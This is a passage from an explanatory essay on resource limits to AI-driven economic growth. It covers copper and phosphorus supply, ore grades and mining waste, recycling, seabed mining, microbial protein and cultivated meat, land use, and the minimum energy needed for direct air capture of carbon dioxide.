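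Simon compares reserves to the stock in a shop, which the owner replenishes as goods sell. Companies have little reason to look for ore they won't need for 50 years. In 1924 the geologist Ira Joralemon expected the world's copper to last barely 20 years, as Crawford recounts in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*. Today identified copper resources total 1.5 billion tonnes, and USGS (2025) estimates that another 3.5 billion remain undiscovered. Together they would last more than 200 years at the present rate. Mining can also expand quickly when demand grows. Mines outside the United States produced 6,100 tonnes of lithium in 1994, and world output reached 290,000 tonnes in 2025, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*.

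However, those five billion tonnes of copper would last only 77 years if mining grew by 2.4% a year, and less than 13 years if it doubled every two years.

In 1980 Simon offered to bet that any raw material would get cheaper. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich accepted, and with two colleagues he chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. By 1990 the prices of all five had fallen and Ehrlich owed $576.07, according to Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*. The result depended heavily on the decade. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. But the 99 periods overlap, so they contain only about 11 separate decades, and the last few periods ended in a boom driven by China's growth. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner,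 2025) extended the prices to 2024. Copper and chromium then cost more than in 1980 after inflation, while an index of 42 commodities was lower.

Price is a poor guide to environmental harm. According to Crawford, producing a given amount of copper now takes 16 times as much stone as it did in 1900, yet the price has stayed mostly flat because mining became about 16 times more efficient. The flat price is good evidence against a shortage, but the mines still had to dispose of the extra rock, and the price of copper includes little of the damage that rock does.

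Crawford would reply that a method of production only has to last until somebody invents a better one. That reasoning is sensible for a stock of ore but works less well for waste, which remains after the mine that produced it is obsolete.

### Why poorer ore means more rock

If a share *G* of the ore is metal (the ore's grade), producing a tonne of metal requires 1/*G* tonnes of ore. As the grade falls, this amount rises slowly at first and then very steeply. A fall from 2% to 1% adds 50 tonnes of ore per tonne of metal, while a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 500. Real mines move more material than this because mills don't recover all the metal, and in an open pit miners also have to remove the barren rock above the ore.

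Binder puts the average grade of mined copper at about 2% in 1900 and 0.5% today. That decline accounts for only a fourfold increase in ore per tonne of copper, so most of the rest of Crawford's sixteenfold increase is probably barren rock from open pits.

As ore grades fall, the energy needed per tonne of metal rises more slowly than the amount of rock. Mills turn ore of any grade into a concentrate of standard richness, so smelting takes the same energy however poor the ore was. Binder cites Fizaine and Court (2015), who compared 34 metals and found that halving the grade raises the energy needed per tonne of metal by about half. The energy for mining and milling alone rises faster, since poorer ores often need finer grinding, and Binder assumes that it doubles when the grade halves. Calvo and colleagues (2016) found that copper ore grades in Chile fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013.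 The mines used 46% more energy to produce 30% more copper, so each tonne took about 12% more energy.

### Copper from ordinary rock

The extreme test of Goeller and Weinberg's principle is to imagine that all the ore has gone. Ordinary rock contains about 0.006% copper, so a tonne of the metal would require some 17,000 tonnes of rock, compared with 200 at today's grade. Crushing and grinding hard rock takes roughly 15 kilowatt-hours per tonne. To supply the present 23 million tonnes of copper a year, the world would have to process

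23 × 10⁶ t ÷ 0.00006 = 3.8 × 10¹¹ t

of rock, or nearly 400 billion tonnes. Grinding it would take about 5,750 terawatt-hours, or 18% of the electricity the world now uses. An economy with abundant solar power could afford that. But the rock would weigh almost four times as much as everything people now extract. Piled 30 metres deep, one year's waste would cover about 8,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Crete.

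Both inputs are probably too optimistic. Some estimates put the copper content of average crust at half that figure, which would double the rock and energy needed. Grinding ordinary rock also would not release the copper. In ore, copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can float away from the rest. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common silicate minerals, and freeing them means destroying the crystals chemically. The Yale geologist Brian Skinner called this difference a mineralogical barrier, and Binder places it at a grade of around 0.1% for copper. Below that grade, the energy needed rises by an estimated factor of 100 to 1,000. Even a 100-fold rise would bring the requirement above 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, about as much electricity as the world generates.

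Geologists have had little reason to survey such poor rock, so nobody knows how sharp the barrier is, but the general point has held up well. MacDonald (1978), in *Long-Term Availability of Natural Resources*, judged that the distribution of elements in the crust rules out the most optimistic view for many key metals. Ayres explains that 12 elements make up more than 99% of the continental crust, and that the scarce ones don't spread out into ever larger bodies of poorer ore. Beryllium, for example, occurs in dozens of minerals, but only one forms mineable deposits.

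Skinner concluded in *Second Iron Age Ahead* (1976) that within a century people would return to depending on iron and other abundant metals. Goeller and Weinberg described a very similar future that year, but they thought it would be comfortable. Nobody would grind up vast amounts of rock for copper when aluminium could do most of the same work for a thirtieth of the energy the grinding would take. Cheap energy keeps materials plentiful mainly by making such substitutes affordable.

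Mining poor ore would do damage much sooner, before grades fell to the barrier. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy with ten times as much equipment would need roughly ten times as much copper in total. Binder estimates that this would raise cumulative mining from 800 million tonnes to more than 5 billion and lower the grade of the last ore mined to about 0.15%. At an average grade of 0.3%, the additional copper would require 1.4 trillion tonnes of ore. Grinding it would take only about eight months of the world's present electricity, spread over the whole expansion. Waste would be a much larger obstacle for a fast-growing economy, because the ground rock would cover an area nearly the size of Belgium to a depth of 30 metres.

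### What solar power and growth would need

Binder also compares the amounts of material needed for the thin solar film described earlier, including its cables and batteries, with the amounts in the ground. The table shows part of his comparison, in millions of tonnes. Eighteen terawatts would meet present demand, and 6,000 terawatts would require covering all the world's land with film.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
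|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | At most 0.19 | No estimate |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | Over 90,000 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | No estimate |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | Over 350 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | Over 260,000 |

Caesium and iodine would run short first, at between 60 and 70 terawatts, which is less than two doublings away. Seawater could supply plenty of iodine at a higher price, and Binder expects engineers could design a film without caesium. Demand for tin and nickel would exceed reserves at around 500 terawatts, and demand for copper at about 1,100. Binder says copper would become a constraint only once film covered most of the land, provided geologists find the 3.5 billion tonnes they expect. The copper they have already identified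 would run out once film covered little more than a quarter of the land.

These are the amounts needed to build the system once, and each part lasts only a year. If nobody recycled the old film, supplying just the present 18 terawatts would use up the world's caesium reserves in a little over three years and its iodine reserves in four. It would also require about 70% of the copper that the world's mines now produce. Such film would therefore depend on very thorough recycling from the start, while sturdier equipment would leave more time to organise it.

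For the economy as a whole, Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne of metal, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. This would slow growth very little, because mining is only about 4% of the supply chain for new equipment. His central growth rate for factories running day and night falls from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Even that drop may be too large, because he assumes manufacturers never switch to cheaper metals. The estimate includes the cost of mining but not the cost of the waste.

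A reader of Binder's series objected that getting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. This is conceivable for gold, which makes up only a few parts per billion of ordinary rock. At four parts per billion, replacing the roughly 3,500 tonnes mined each year would mean processing nearly 900 billion tonnes of rock. At about $140 per tonne, that would cost more than world output. Ordinary mining and milling costs perhaps a tenth as much, but dissolving the rock could raise the cost to that level.

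People would use less of a mineral as its price rose. They could use far less gold, because most of it goes into jewellery and bars. People already hold about 220,000 tonnes above ground, and electronics manufacturers need under 300 tonnes a year, so melting down existing gold could supply them for centuries. Silver use would be harder to cut because industry uses more than half of it, much of it in solar panels, though panel-makers have begun to replace it with copper.

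### Phosphorus has no substitute

All living cells need phosphorus, so no amount of energy will let farmers replace it. Nearly all of it comes from phosphate rock. Ayres points out that soil soon turns the phosphorus in fertiliser into forms that plants can't easily use. He thought the rock would probably last a couple of hundred years, after which scarcity would be a serious problem.

Newer estimates are more reassuring. USGS (2026) puts phosphate rock reserves at 73 billion tonnes, about 290 years' worth at the present rate of mining, and resources at more than 300 billion tonnes, about 1,200 years' worth. USGS (2025) expects no imminent shortage but confirms that phosphorus has no substitute in agriculture. The Institute of Ecology had earlier predicted that known potential supplies would run out before 2100. Resources for the Future's *A Worst Case Approach to Mineral Availability* traces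 such fears to confusion over what forecasters mean by terms like "known supplies".

Phosphorus is also one of the 12 abundant elements, making up roughly 0.1% of ordinary rock. If every phosphate deposit were gone, supplying today's fertiliser would mean processing about 30 billion tonnes of common rock a year. That would be very undesirable, but it is less than a tenth of the amount for copper. Demand for phosphorus should also grow more slowly than demand for metals, because additional robots would need metals but not food. Well before anyone had to mine common rock, cheap energy and labour could be used to recover phosphorus from sewage and manure.

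The more immediate risk with phosphorus is political. The Sustainable Phosphorus Alliance explains in *Could Critical Mineral Designation for Phosphate Rock Ease Market Tension* that reserves are adequate but lie in a few countries, which gives those countries considerable power over the market. Morocco has about two-thirds of the world's reserves. For now, phosphorus does more harm by washing off fields into rivers and lakes than by being scarce.

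### Finding ore and opening mines

Copper is in short supply in 2026, though the world is nowhere near running out. The International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, had expected a surplus this year but by spring was forecasting a deficit of 150,000 tonnes, according to The Northern Miner's *RANKED*. That deficit is only about half a percent of refined output, but the price was close to a record. Energy had become more expensive, and there was too little sulphuric acid, which is needed for a fifth of copper production. Most of the world's sulphur is a by-product of oil and gas refining, so if the world gave up those fuels, it would need to get more sulphur from other sources.

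Ten mines supply more than a fifth of the world's copper. In 2025, accidents at two very large mines, Grasberg in Indonesia and Kamoa-Kakula in the Democratic Republic of Congo, took hundreds of thousands of tonnes off the market, as *RANKED* reports. Robots could spare miners from such dangers and make it cheaper to follow a rich seam underground than to dig an open pit. Mining underground this way would leave far less barren rock on the surface.

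*Findings and Implications*, a study of long-run mineral supply, argues that real depletion would make costs rise slowly over years and decades. A sudden shortage like this one has more to do with how long mines take to open. S&P Global, a data company, found that mines opened between 2020 and 2023 took almost 18 years on average to go from discovery to production. Construction usually takes only a few of those years. Drilling, engineering studies, finance, permits and lawsuits take most of the rest. An economy that doubled every two years would grow about 500-fold in that time, so the growth Binder describes would be impossible unless mines opened much faster.

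AI can help explorers find ore. They have more old drilling records, maps, satellite images and measurements of the Earth's magnetism and gravity than any one geologist could read. A model can combine these data, estimate where ore might lie, and choose the next drill hole to reduce the uncertainty most. KoBold Metals, a Californian company founded in 2018, works this way. Its best-known project is the Mingomba deposit in Zambia, where the copper grade is about 3.6%. At that grade, producing a tonne of copper takes about 28 tonnes of ore, a seventh of the amount needed at today's average grade, so finding such deposits may be the most useful way for AI to reduce mining waste.

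But earlier explorers had already found copper at Mingomba before KoBold invested in it, and the company doesn't expect to produce any until the 2030s. One success also doesn't show how often the models succeed. Only a tiny share of prospects ever becomes a mine, so a fair test would have to count every target the models recommended, including those where drilling found nothing, and compare the results with those of geologists working without AI.

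### How far recycling can go

No law of physics prevents people from using the same metal again and again. Ayres makes this point against economists who thought the second law of thermodynamics meant industry must eventually run down. He argues that with enough energy, people could recycle even a scarce metal like platinum indefinitely.

The practical obstacle is that most of the metal isn't available to recycle. Nearly half of the zinc from past and present reserves appears to be above ground and in use, according to The Solutions Journal, and nobody can recycle a roof while people are living under it. If products last *L* years and use grows at a rate *g*, the scrap available today comes from what people bought *L* years ago. Even perfect recycling can then supply only

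(1 + *g*)^(−*L*)

of present demand. For products that last 30 years, that is 49% when use grows by 2.4% a year. When use doubles every two years, it is about 0.003%. Recycling can therefore do a great deal for an economy that has stopped growing and almost nothing for the early stages of an industrial explosion.

Recycling also loses some metal each time. If recyclers recover 90% of the copper from equipment that lasts 30 years, 73% of the original is left after 90 years, and mines have to supply the rest. Recycling today falls far short of that. Refineries produced 29 million tonnes of copper in 2025 and mines only 23 million, so scrap supplied at most about a fifth of refined copper. Specialised metals are recycled very little. In 2011 the UN's resource panel examined 60 metals and found that for 34 of them, less than 1% of the metal in discarded products was recycled.

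Cheap labour would help metal recycling more than cheap energy would. Old circuit boards contain far more copper and gold per tonne than ore does, but somebody has to collect them, take them apart and keep the alloys separate. Robots could do this for every discarded phone, though newly mined metal would get cheaper too.

### Where the waste goes

Tailings are the ground rock left after a mill removes the metal. Companies usually pump them out as a wet sludge and keep them behind a dam. In 2019 a dam at an iron mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. In February 2025 a dam at a Chinese-owned copper plant in Zambia released acidic waste into a tributary of the Kafue, one of the country's main rivers. The waste killed fish far downstream and forced the city of Kitwe to shut off its water supply. Tailings can cause harm even when the dam holds, because many copper tailings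 contain sulphides that react with air and water to form acid, and this can go on for centuries.

Mining companies can store tailings more safely by pressing the water out and stacking them dry, or by mixing them with cement and putting them back underground. Both methods take more energy and work than a pond, so AI-enabled abundance would make them much cheaper. But the company pays for dry stacking, while people downstream get most of the benefit. Grasberg, one of the richest copper and gold mines in the world, still releases most of its tailings into a river, with the Indonesian government's permission. Cheap robots would make a strict law on tailings easier to obey, but without one, companies would mainly use them to dig more cheaply.

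The same problem arises on the deep seabed, where no single government can pass the law. Potato-sized nodules lie on the floor of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, 4 to 6 kilometres down. Binder cites estimates that they contain 270 million tonnes of nickel, more than all the reserves on land, as well as 230 million tonnes of copper. A vehicle can vacuum them up without blasting or digging a pit, and robots are well suited to the work. But the nodules grow only a few millimetres in a million years, and many animals live on them or in the mud around them.

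Two months after a 2022 seabed mining test, scientists found 37% fewer animals and 32% fewer species in the mining vehicle's tracks. Another team studied a strip of seabed 44 years after a test machine scraped it in 1979. Some animals had come back, but the tracks were still visible. The International Seabed Authority, which governs seabed mining beyond national waters, has spent more than a decade negotiating rules for it. In April 2025 the United States, which has never joined the authority, ordered its officials to speed up permits under American law.

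## Can bioreactors replace enough farmland?

Farming causes most of the pressure on land, wild species, fresh water and nutrient flows, so most of that pressure would remain even with clean power and careful mining. In *Projected environmental benefits of replacing beef with microbial protein*, Humpenöder, Bodirsky and colleagues (2022) report that livestock use 80% of farmland, counting pasture and the cropland that grows feed. Feed crops also take 41% of the water used in farming. Yet animals supply only about 40% of the protein people eat.

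A bioreactor is a closed tank in which operators control the temperature, acidity and nutrient supply so that cells multiply quickly. If bioreactors supplied the protein that now comes from animals, people could farm much less land without eating less.

### What goes into the tanks

Microbial protein is made of microbes that people or animals can eat. The Finnish company Solar Foods grows bacteria on hydrogen and sells them as a powder called Solein. Hydrogen and oxygen from an electrolyser go into a tank with carbon dioxide, ammonia and a few minerals. The bacteria get energy by combining the hydrogen with oxygen, and use it to turn carbon dioxide into protein and other cell material, much as plants use energy from sunlight. Machines then spin out the water and dry the cells. Food for people needs a further step to remove most of the DNA and RNA, which the human body turns into uric acid,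 a cause of gout. Farm animals have an enzyme that breaks down uric acid, so they can eat the whole cells.

Precision fermentation makes one chosen protein, such as the casein in milk or the albumin in egg white. Engineers copy the gene for the protein into a yeast or another microbe, feed the microbe sugar, and separate out the protein. Drug companies have made insulin this way since the 1980s. The meat substitute Quorn comes from a simpler process, in which a fungus grows on glucose from wheat and people eat the fungus itself.

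Cultivated meat is grown from animal cells. Technicians take a small tissue sample, pick out cells that keep dividing, and move them through larger and larger tanks. The cells grow in a medium of sugar, amino acids, vitamins, salts and signalling proteins called growth factors. They then have to mature into muscle and fat, on an edible scaffold if the product is to resemble steak instead of mince.

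Precision fermentation and cultivated meat still need fields, because the sugar they use comes from cane, beet or maize, and the amino acids for animal cells usually come from soya or from other microbes grown on sugar. Humpenöder's team assumes that producing a tonne of dry microbes takes 4.3 tonnes of dry sugar cane. Only the hydrogen process can do without crops entirely.

### Protein from a hectare of sunlight

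Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, calculated how much protein a sunny hectare could yield. They used records from 628 solar farms for solar panel output, laboratory experiments for bacterial growth, and fermentation industry data for the energy needed for stirring, cooling and drying. For crops, they used average yields from around the world.

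A hectare of solar farm supplying hydrogen-fed bacteria would yield 15 tonnes of protein a year, enough for more than 500 people. A hectare of soya, the best protein crop, yields 1.1 tonnes, enough for 40. If the hectare grew sugar beet to feed microbes instead, with a few panels to power the tanks, it would yield 2.7 tonnes. The solar-powered system yields more because panels capture much more of the sun's energy than leaves do and work all year. Bacteria are also about two-thirds protein by dry weight and don't grow roots or stalks.

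The estimate leaves out the energy needed to build the factories, and nobody has confirmed the laboratory growth figures at full scale. But the solar farms in the sample were less productive than new ones, and an advantage of nearly fourteen to one leaves plenty of room for error. The panels could also be installed in a desert, where soya won't grow.

Tanks would waste much less nitrogen too. Crops absorb only about half the nitrogen that farmers apply, and much of the rest washes into rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen. *Microbes*, a 2021 review, notes that almost all the nitrogen in a bioreactor ends up in the product. Growing everyone's protein in tanks would take about 34 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, based on the amount of ammonia that Leger and colleagues allow. In Humpenöder's model, fertiliser factories and crops fixed 172 million tonnes of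 nitrogen for farming in 2020. People would still excrete most of the 34 million tonnes, so cities would need good sewage treatment, but sewage is easier to collect than runoff from a field.

### The electricity bill for food

Feeding 8.2 billion people 2,500 kilocalories a day takes

8.2 × 10⁹ × 2,500 × 365 ÷ 860 = 8.7 × 10¹² kWh

or 8,700 terawatt-hours of food energy a year, since a kilowatt-hour is 860 kilocalories. If tanks turned 20–40% of their electricity into food energy, the world would need between 22,000 and 43,000 terawatt-hours to run them. It used nearly 32,000 for all purposes in 2025.

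Even 20% is better than present technology can do. The midpoints of the ranges that Leger and colleagues give for hydrogen-fed bacteria lead to these figures:

| Step | Electricity per kilogram of dry bacteria |
|---|---|
| Splitting water | 24.8 kWh |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from the air | 3.8 kWh |
| Making ammonia and other nutrients | 1.6 kWh |
| Stirring and cooling the tank | 3.2 kWh |
| Drying and purifying | 4.4 kWh |
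| Total | 37.8 kWh |

A kilogram of dry bacteria holds about 5.6 kilowatt-hours of energy, so the process is about 15% efficient. At that efficiency, producing the whole human diet would take about 59,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, nearly twice the world's current use. Solar farms supplying this would cover 340,000 to 690,000 square kilometres, depending on how closely the panels are spaced. That is about 1% of today's farmland, so the main obstacle is the cost of electricity and equipment rather than land.

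People don't need to get their starch and oil from bacteria, though. Making a kilogram of bacterial protein takes about 58 kilowatt-hours, and Leger and colleagues assume that a person eats 80 grams of protein a day. Making all of everyone's protein this way would take about 14,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 44% of present electricity use.

Replacing only the meat of cattle, sheep and goats would take far less electricity. The world produces roughly 95 million tonnes of this meat a year, which contains about 13 million tonnes of protein. Making that much protein from bacteria would take around 740 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the growth in the world's solar output in 2025. The solar farms would cover 9,000 square kilometres, about the size of Cyprus, while the world's pastures cover 32 million square kilometres (though many of those also support dairy cows). Beef uses so much land for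 the protein it provides that even an inefficient substitute could spare most of it.

Indoor farming is much less promising for staple foods. Crops grown on shelves under lamps need little water, fertiliser or pesticide and give very high yields per square metre of floor. But lamps lose much of their electricity as heat, plants store only a small fraction of the light, and half of what they store is in parts people don't eat. Perhaps 2% of the electricity becomes food energy, so feeding the world this way would take about 14 times as much electricity as the world uses now. A solar farm powering lamps for maize would take up about as much land as an ordinary maize field. Lettuce and herbs make more sense because people buy them for freshness instead of calories, but even so, Plenty, one of the best-funded American indoor farming companies, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2025. Cheap power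 and robots would help such farms, but replacing lettuce fields would spare very little land.

### What happens to forests if people eat less beef

Humpenöder and colleagues used a computer model of world land use to test a shift from meat to microbial protein. For each region, the model calculates the cheapest way to meet demand for food, given the local climate, soil, water and trade. In the baseline, population and incomes grow much as they do now. In three other scenarios, microbial protein gradually replaces 20%, 50% or 80% of the beef, lamb and goat meat that each person eats by 2050. The scenarios assume that the microbes grow on sugar cane, because products of that kind are already in shops.

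| Share of meat replaced by 2050 | Forest cleared a year (million hectares) | Net carbon dioxide from land use (billion tonnes a year) | Methane from farming (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 5.5 | 282 |
| 20% | 3.7 | 2.4 | 250 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 210 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 172 |

Replacing the first fifth of the meat cuts deforestation by 56%. In the baseline, demand for beef keeps rising and ranchers clear forest for new pasture, especially in sub-Saharan Africa. Replacing a fifth of the meat keeps total demand roughly level, so ranchers need no more pasture overall. Replacing more than that adds less benefit for forests because there is less clearing left to prevent. Methane falls more steadily because emissions drop by about the same amount for each cow not raised.

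The 56% cut is measured against a future in which deforestation more than doubles. Replacing a fifth of the meat would only bring clearing in 2050 back to the model's 2020 rate of 3.7 million hectares a year. The world would still lose 78 million hectares of forest between 2020 and 2050, about the area of Turkey.

Even with 80% of the meat replaced, farms use only 8% less water and fix only 9% less nitrogen than in the baseline. Most of the water and nitrogen goes to crops that people, pigs and poultry eat, and the microbes need sugar cane. Earlier product comparisons cited by Humpenöder and colleagues suggest that sugar-fed protein has little environmental advantage over pork or chicken. Hydrogen-fed bacteria could do more, especially if they also replaced soya as animal feed.

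The model leaves out the bioreactors' energy use and assumes that people will eat the product. Leaving out the energy use matters little if the electricity is clean.

### Tanks and prices in 2026

Solar Foods' first factory can make 160 tonnes of Solein a year. According to Inderes' *The ramp up of production at Solar Foods 01 production facility*, the factory produces one gram per litre of tank per hour, which implies a working tank volume of about 18,000 litres. Matching the protein in the world's beef, lamb and goat meat would take more than 120,000 such factories.

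A larger factory should be cheaper per tonne. Quartr's *Solar Foods (SFOODS) H1 2024 earnings summary* reports that the company expected its next factory to have 50 to 100 times the capacity and cost €150–420 million, or around €19,000–26,000 per tonne of yearly output. At this price, factories to replace all that meat would cost €370–520 billion, about half a percent of one year's world GDP, which the world could pay even without robots.

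However, repaying the cost of such a factory over 20 years at 10% interest would add €2–3 to each kilogram of powder. Leger and colleagues estimated the entire cost at only $2.60 a kilogram, or about $4 per kilogram of protein, so early factories' costs will probably be higher. In their figures, a kilogram of protein costs about $7 from whey and about $13 from Quorn's fungus, but only $2.50 from fishmeal and $1 from soya meal. Matching soya meal's price would require electricity at under $18 per megawatt-hour, even if the tanks and labour were free. Electricity from the average new solar farm now costs $44 per megawatt-hour.

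Solar Foods has therefore started with sports nutrition, where customers will pay more. Its *Half-year report January–June 2026* (2026) shows revenue of €0.1 million and a loss of €7.4 million. The Finnish government has offered €77.8 million for the second factory if the company can find the rest of the money. In an investment analyst's note, *Solar Foods H1'26*, Westerholm (2026) calls the electricity price critical to production and reports that a customer with a €1.4 million order went into liquidation. Selling to athletes may keep the company in business, but it frees little farmland, because Solein's closest competitor is whey, a by-product of cheese, and farmers would keep most of the same cows even if athletes stopped buying whey.

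Cultivated meat is in more trouble. In 2022 the American company GOOD Meat planned tanks of 250,000 litres and began building a smaller plant in Singapore for about $46 million, which never opened. Watson (2026), in *GOOD Meat’s Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction*, reports that a court officer has seized the plant's unused tanks, the largest of which holds 6,000 litres, and will auction them on 15 December. The plant was meant to produce tens of thousands of pounds of meat a year, so it cost at least $1 million per tonne of yearly capacity, about 40 times what Solar Foods expects to pay. Josh Tetrick, who runs GOOD Meat's parent company, has concluded that plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars can't cover their costs.

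Other companies have closed or changed course. Believer Meats shut down in late 2025, and by June its rival Upside Foods was interested in buying the empty factory (Harvey, 2026, *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*). The Israeli company Steakholder Foods switched to plant-based meat because it would probably have failed otherwise, its chief executive told Harvey (2026, *If we didn’t shift, we probably wouldn’t survive*). Investors put more than $5 billion into alternative proteins in 2021 (The Week, 2026, *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry*), but funding has since dried up.

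Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, blames the industry's troubles on a shortage of capital and slow regulators, not the science. The first cultivated burger cost €250,000 in 2013. Its maker, Mosa Meat, says it has since cut costs by a factor of 100,000, which Friedrich works out at about €8 a pound. Wildtype, which grows salmon cells, spends less than $10 a pound on ingredients. Friedrich is a longtime advocate of these products, and the figures come from companies that need investors. The figures show remarkable progress in the laboratory, but they don't show that a large plant would work, and GOOD Meat and Believer Meats failed at that stage.

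### Which of these costs would fall

Animal cells are difficult to grow because they normally live inside a body that protects them. They divide about once a day, while a stray bacterium can divide every half-hour and quickly outgrow them. Every pipe and valve has to be sterile, and one mistake can spoil a whole batch. The cells also need oxygen, which hardly dissolves in water. Brewers of tougher microbes solve this by stirring hard and blowing in air, but rough stirring kills animal cells because they have no rigid wall.

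Hydrogen-fed bacteria can survive hard stirring, which they need because hydrogen dissolves even less readily than oxygen. Their main problem in a large tank is overheating. About two-thirds of the energy in the hydrogen turns into heat, so a 250,000-litre tank working at Solar Foods' rate would give off about 3 megawatts. A tank twice as wide and twice as tall produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much wall to cool it through, so engineers have to add cooling coils or build more, smaller tanks.

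Cheap labour and energy would help with nearly all of this. Steel tanks are expensive mainly because skilled people have to weld, polish, install and inspect them. Robots could do that work and run the plant around the clock, without bringing in microbes the way human skin does. Cheap electricity would lower the cost of hydrogen, which accounts for most of the cost of the bacteria, as well as the cost of stirring and cooling. The electrolyser that makes the hydrogen also produces the oxygen the bacteria need.

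The growth medium for animal cells is a harder problem. Growth factors are expensive because suppliers make them in small amounts to medical standards, so larger factories should lower the price. AI may also find cells that need fewer of them. But the sugar and amino acids in the medium would still come from fields, and cow cells would still divide more slowly than bacteria, even if labour were cheap. Of the three processes, hydrogen-fed bacteria would gain the most from AI-enabled abundance.

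Abundance would also make farming cheaper. Robots could mend fences, herd cattle and harvest soya, and they could clear forest for new pasture at very little cost. Beef would still need land and years of feeding, so bioreactors would have an advantage where land is expensive. But much of the clearing happens where land is cheap, and the price of beef there could fall almost as fast as the price of its substitutes.

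### Taste, bans and farm votes

People don't choose food by its price per kilogram of protein. Beans are already cheaper than beef and take far less land, yet beef consumption keeps growing. Solein is a powder that food companies add to other products, so it can replace whey more easily than steak. Quorn's fungus has a texture closer to meat, but after 40 years on sale it remains a small business. Cultivated meat could be the most like conventional meat, but it is also the furthest from being cheap. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) lists doubts about its safety and halal status among the remaining obstacles.

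Governments can keep even a cheap and tasty product off the market. Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023, as have a handful of American states, including Florida, and the European Union has not approved any. Solein is closer to EU approval. In November 2026 the EU's food safety agency judged it safe for its proposed uses, and Agronomics, an investor in its maker, Solar Foods, expects final approval to take another seven to nine months (*Solar Foods receive EFSA positive opinion*).

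Bans are partly meant to protect rural livelihoods. A rancher whose land is good only for grazing has little to sell besides livestock, and rural voters have great influence in many parliaments. In poor countries, cattle also pull ploughs and serve as savings that a family can sell in a bad year. Abundance might reduce the opposition if governments could afford to compensate farmers generously. But opposition might also grow, because farmers who had lost their jobs to robots would depend even more on the value of their land.

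These objections apply least to animal feed. The EU has allowed bacterial protein in feed for pigs and salmon since 1995. If cheap solar power brought its price below that of soya meal, feed companies would switch, and neither shoppers nor ranchers would have to agree. That would spare cropland rather than pasture, and relieve pressure on the fish stocks used for fishmeal.

### Would the spared land go back to nature?

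Land can recover without much help. After the Soviet Union broke up, farmers abandoned tens of millions of hectares of fields, and grassland and young forest spread over much of the area. New England's forests also grew back after farming moved west. The original species do not always return, and tropical forest takes many decades to regain its full variety.

In Humpenöder's model, farmers plough most of the spared pasture to grow crops for a larger and richer population, rather than letting it go wild. This still helps, because they would otherwise have cleared forest for those crops. But Humpenöder and colleagues warn that growing energy crops on the old pasture could cancel the gain, and they recommend combining any such policy with forest protection. Cheap solar power would weaken the case for energy crops, since a solar farm yields far more energy per hectare.

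Subsidies can also keep land in use. The European Union spends nearly a third of its budget on farming and pays much of the money by the hectare, generally on condition that the land stays fit for crops or grazing. An owner who lets a field turn into woodland may lose the payment. The EU could instead pay owners the same amount to let trees grow, which would cost no more and require no new technology.

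## Can carbon dioxide be taken back out of the air?

Forests that regrow on spared farmland take carbon dioxide out of the air. Each year people remove the equivalent of about 5% of the world's emissions, and 99.9% of that removal is by natural means such as planting trees, according to Terra Daily's *Carbon dioxide removal slow to take off, alarming scientists*. But a forest stops gaining carbon once it matures, and a fire can release decades of stored carbon in days.

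Governments now need more carbon dioxide removal than forests can offer. *What Will It Actually Take to Scale Carbon Dioxide Removal?* (Lapointe, 2026) reports that negotiators at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 discussed how to bring temperatures back down after warming passes 1.5°C. Climate scientists call this temporary excess overshoot. Reversing it means cutting emissions almost to zero and then removing more carbon dioxide than people still emit. Cheap energy and machinery would help direct air capture more than any other removal method. In direct air capture, machines separate carbon dioxide from the air, usually to store it underground.

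### The least energy it could take

Gases mix by themselves, but separating them takes work. Carbon dioxide makes up about 0.042% of the air, and for a gas that dilute the smallest possible amount of work per mole (44 grams) is

*RT* ln(1/0.00042) = 8.314 × 298 × 7.78 ≈ 19,300 joules

where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the temperature in kelvins, here 25°C. A tonne contains about 22,700 moles, so the minimum is 0.44 billion joules, or 120 kilowatt-hours. An American home uses that much electricity in about four days. A review of more than 800 papers, van der Spek, Bardow and colleagues (2025), in *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews*, gives a range of 19,400 to 21,100 joules per mole. Their range is slightly higher because a real machine takes much of the carbon dioxide out of each batch of air, and the last of it is more dilute than the first.

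The minimum energy for separating carbon dioxide depends on the logarithm of its concentration, so dilution raises it relatively little. The exhaust of a coal plant is about 12% carbon dioxide, nearly 300 times as concentrated as air, but the minimum energy for air is only about 3.6 times higher. Dilution has a greater effect on the size of the machine. A tonne of carbon dioxide is spread through about 1.3 million cubic metres of air, so a machine that catches three-quarters of the carbon dioxide passing through it has to move about 1.7 million cubic metres to collect a tonne.

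AI can't lower this minimum, but real plants use so much more energy that there is plenty left to improve.

### Filters, kilns and trays

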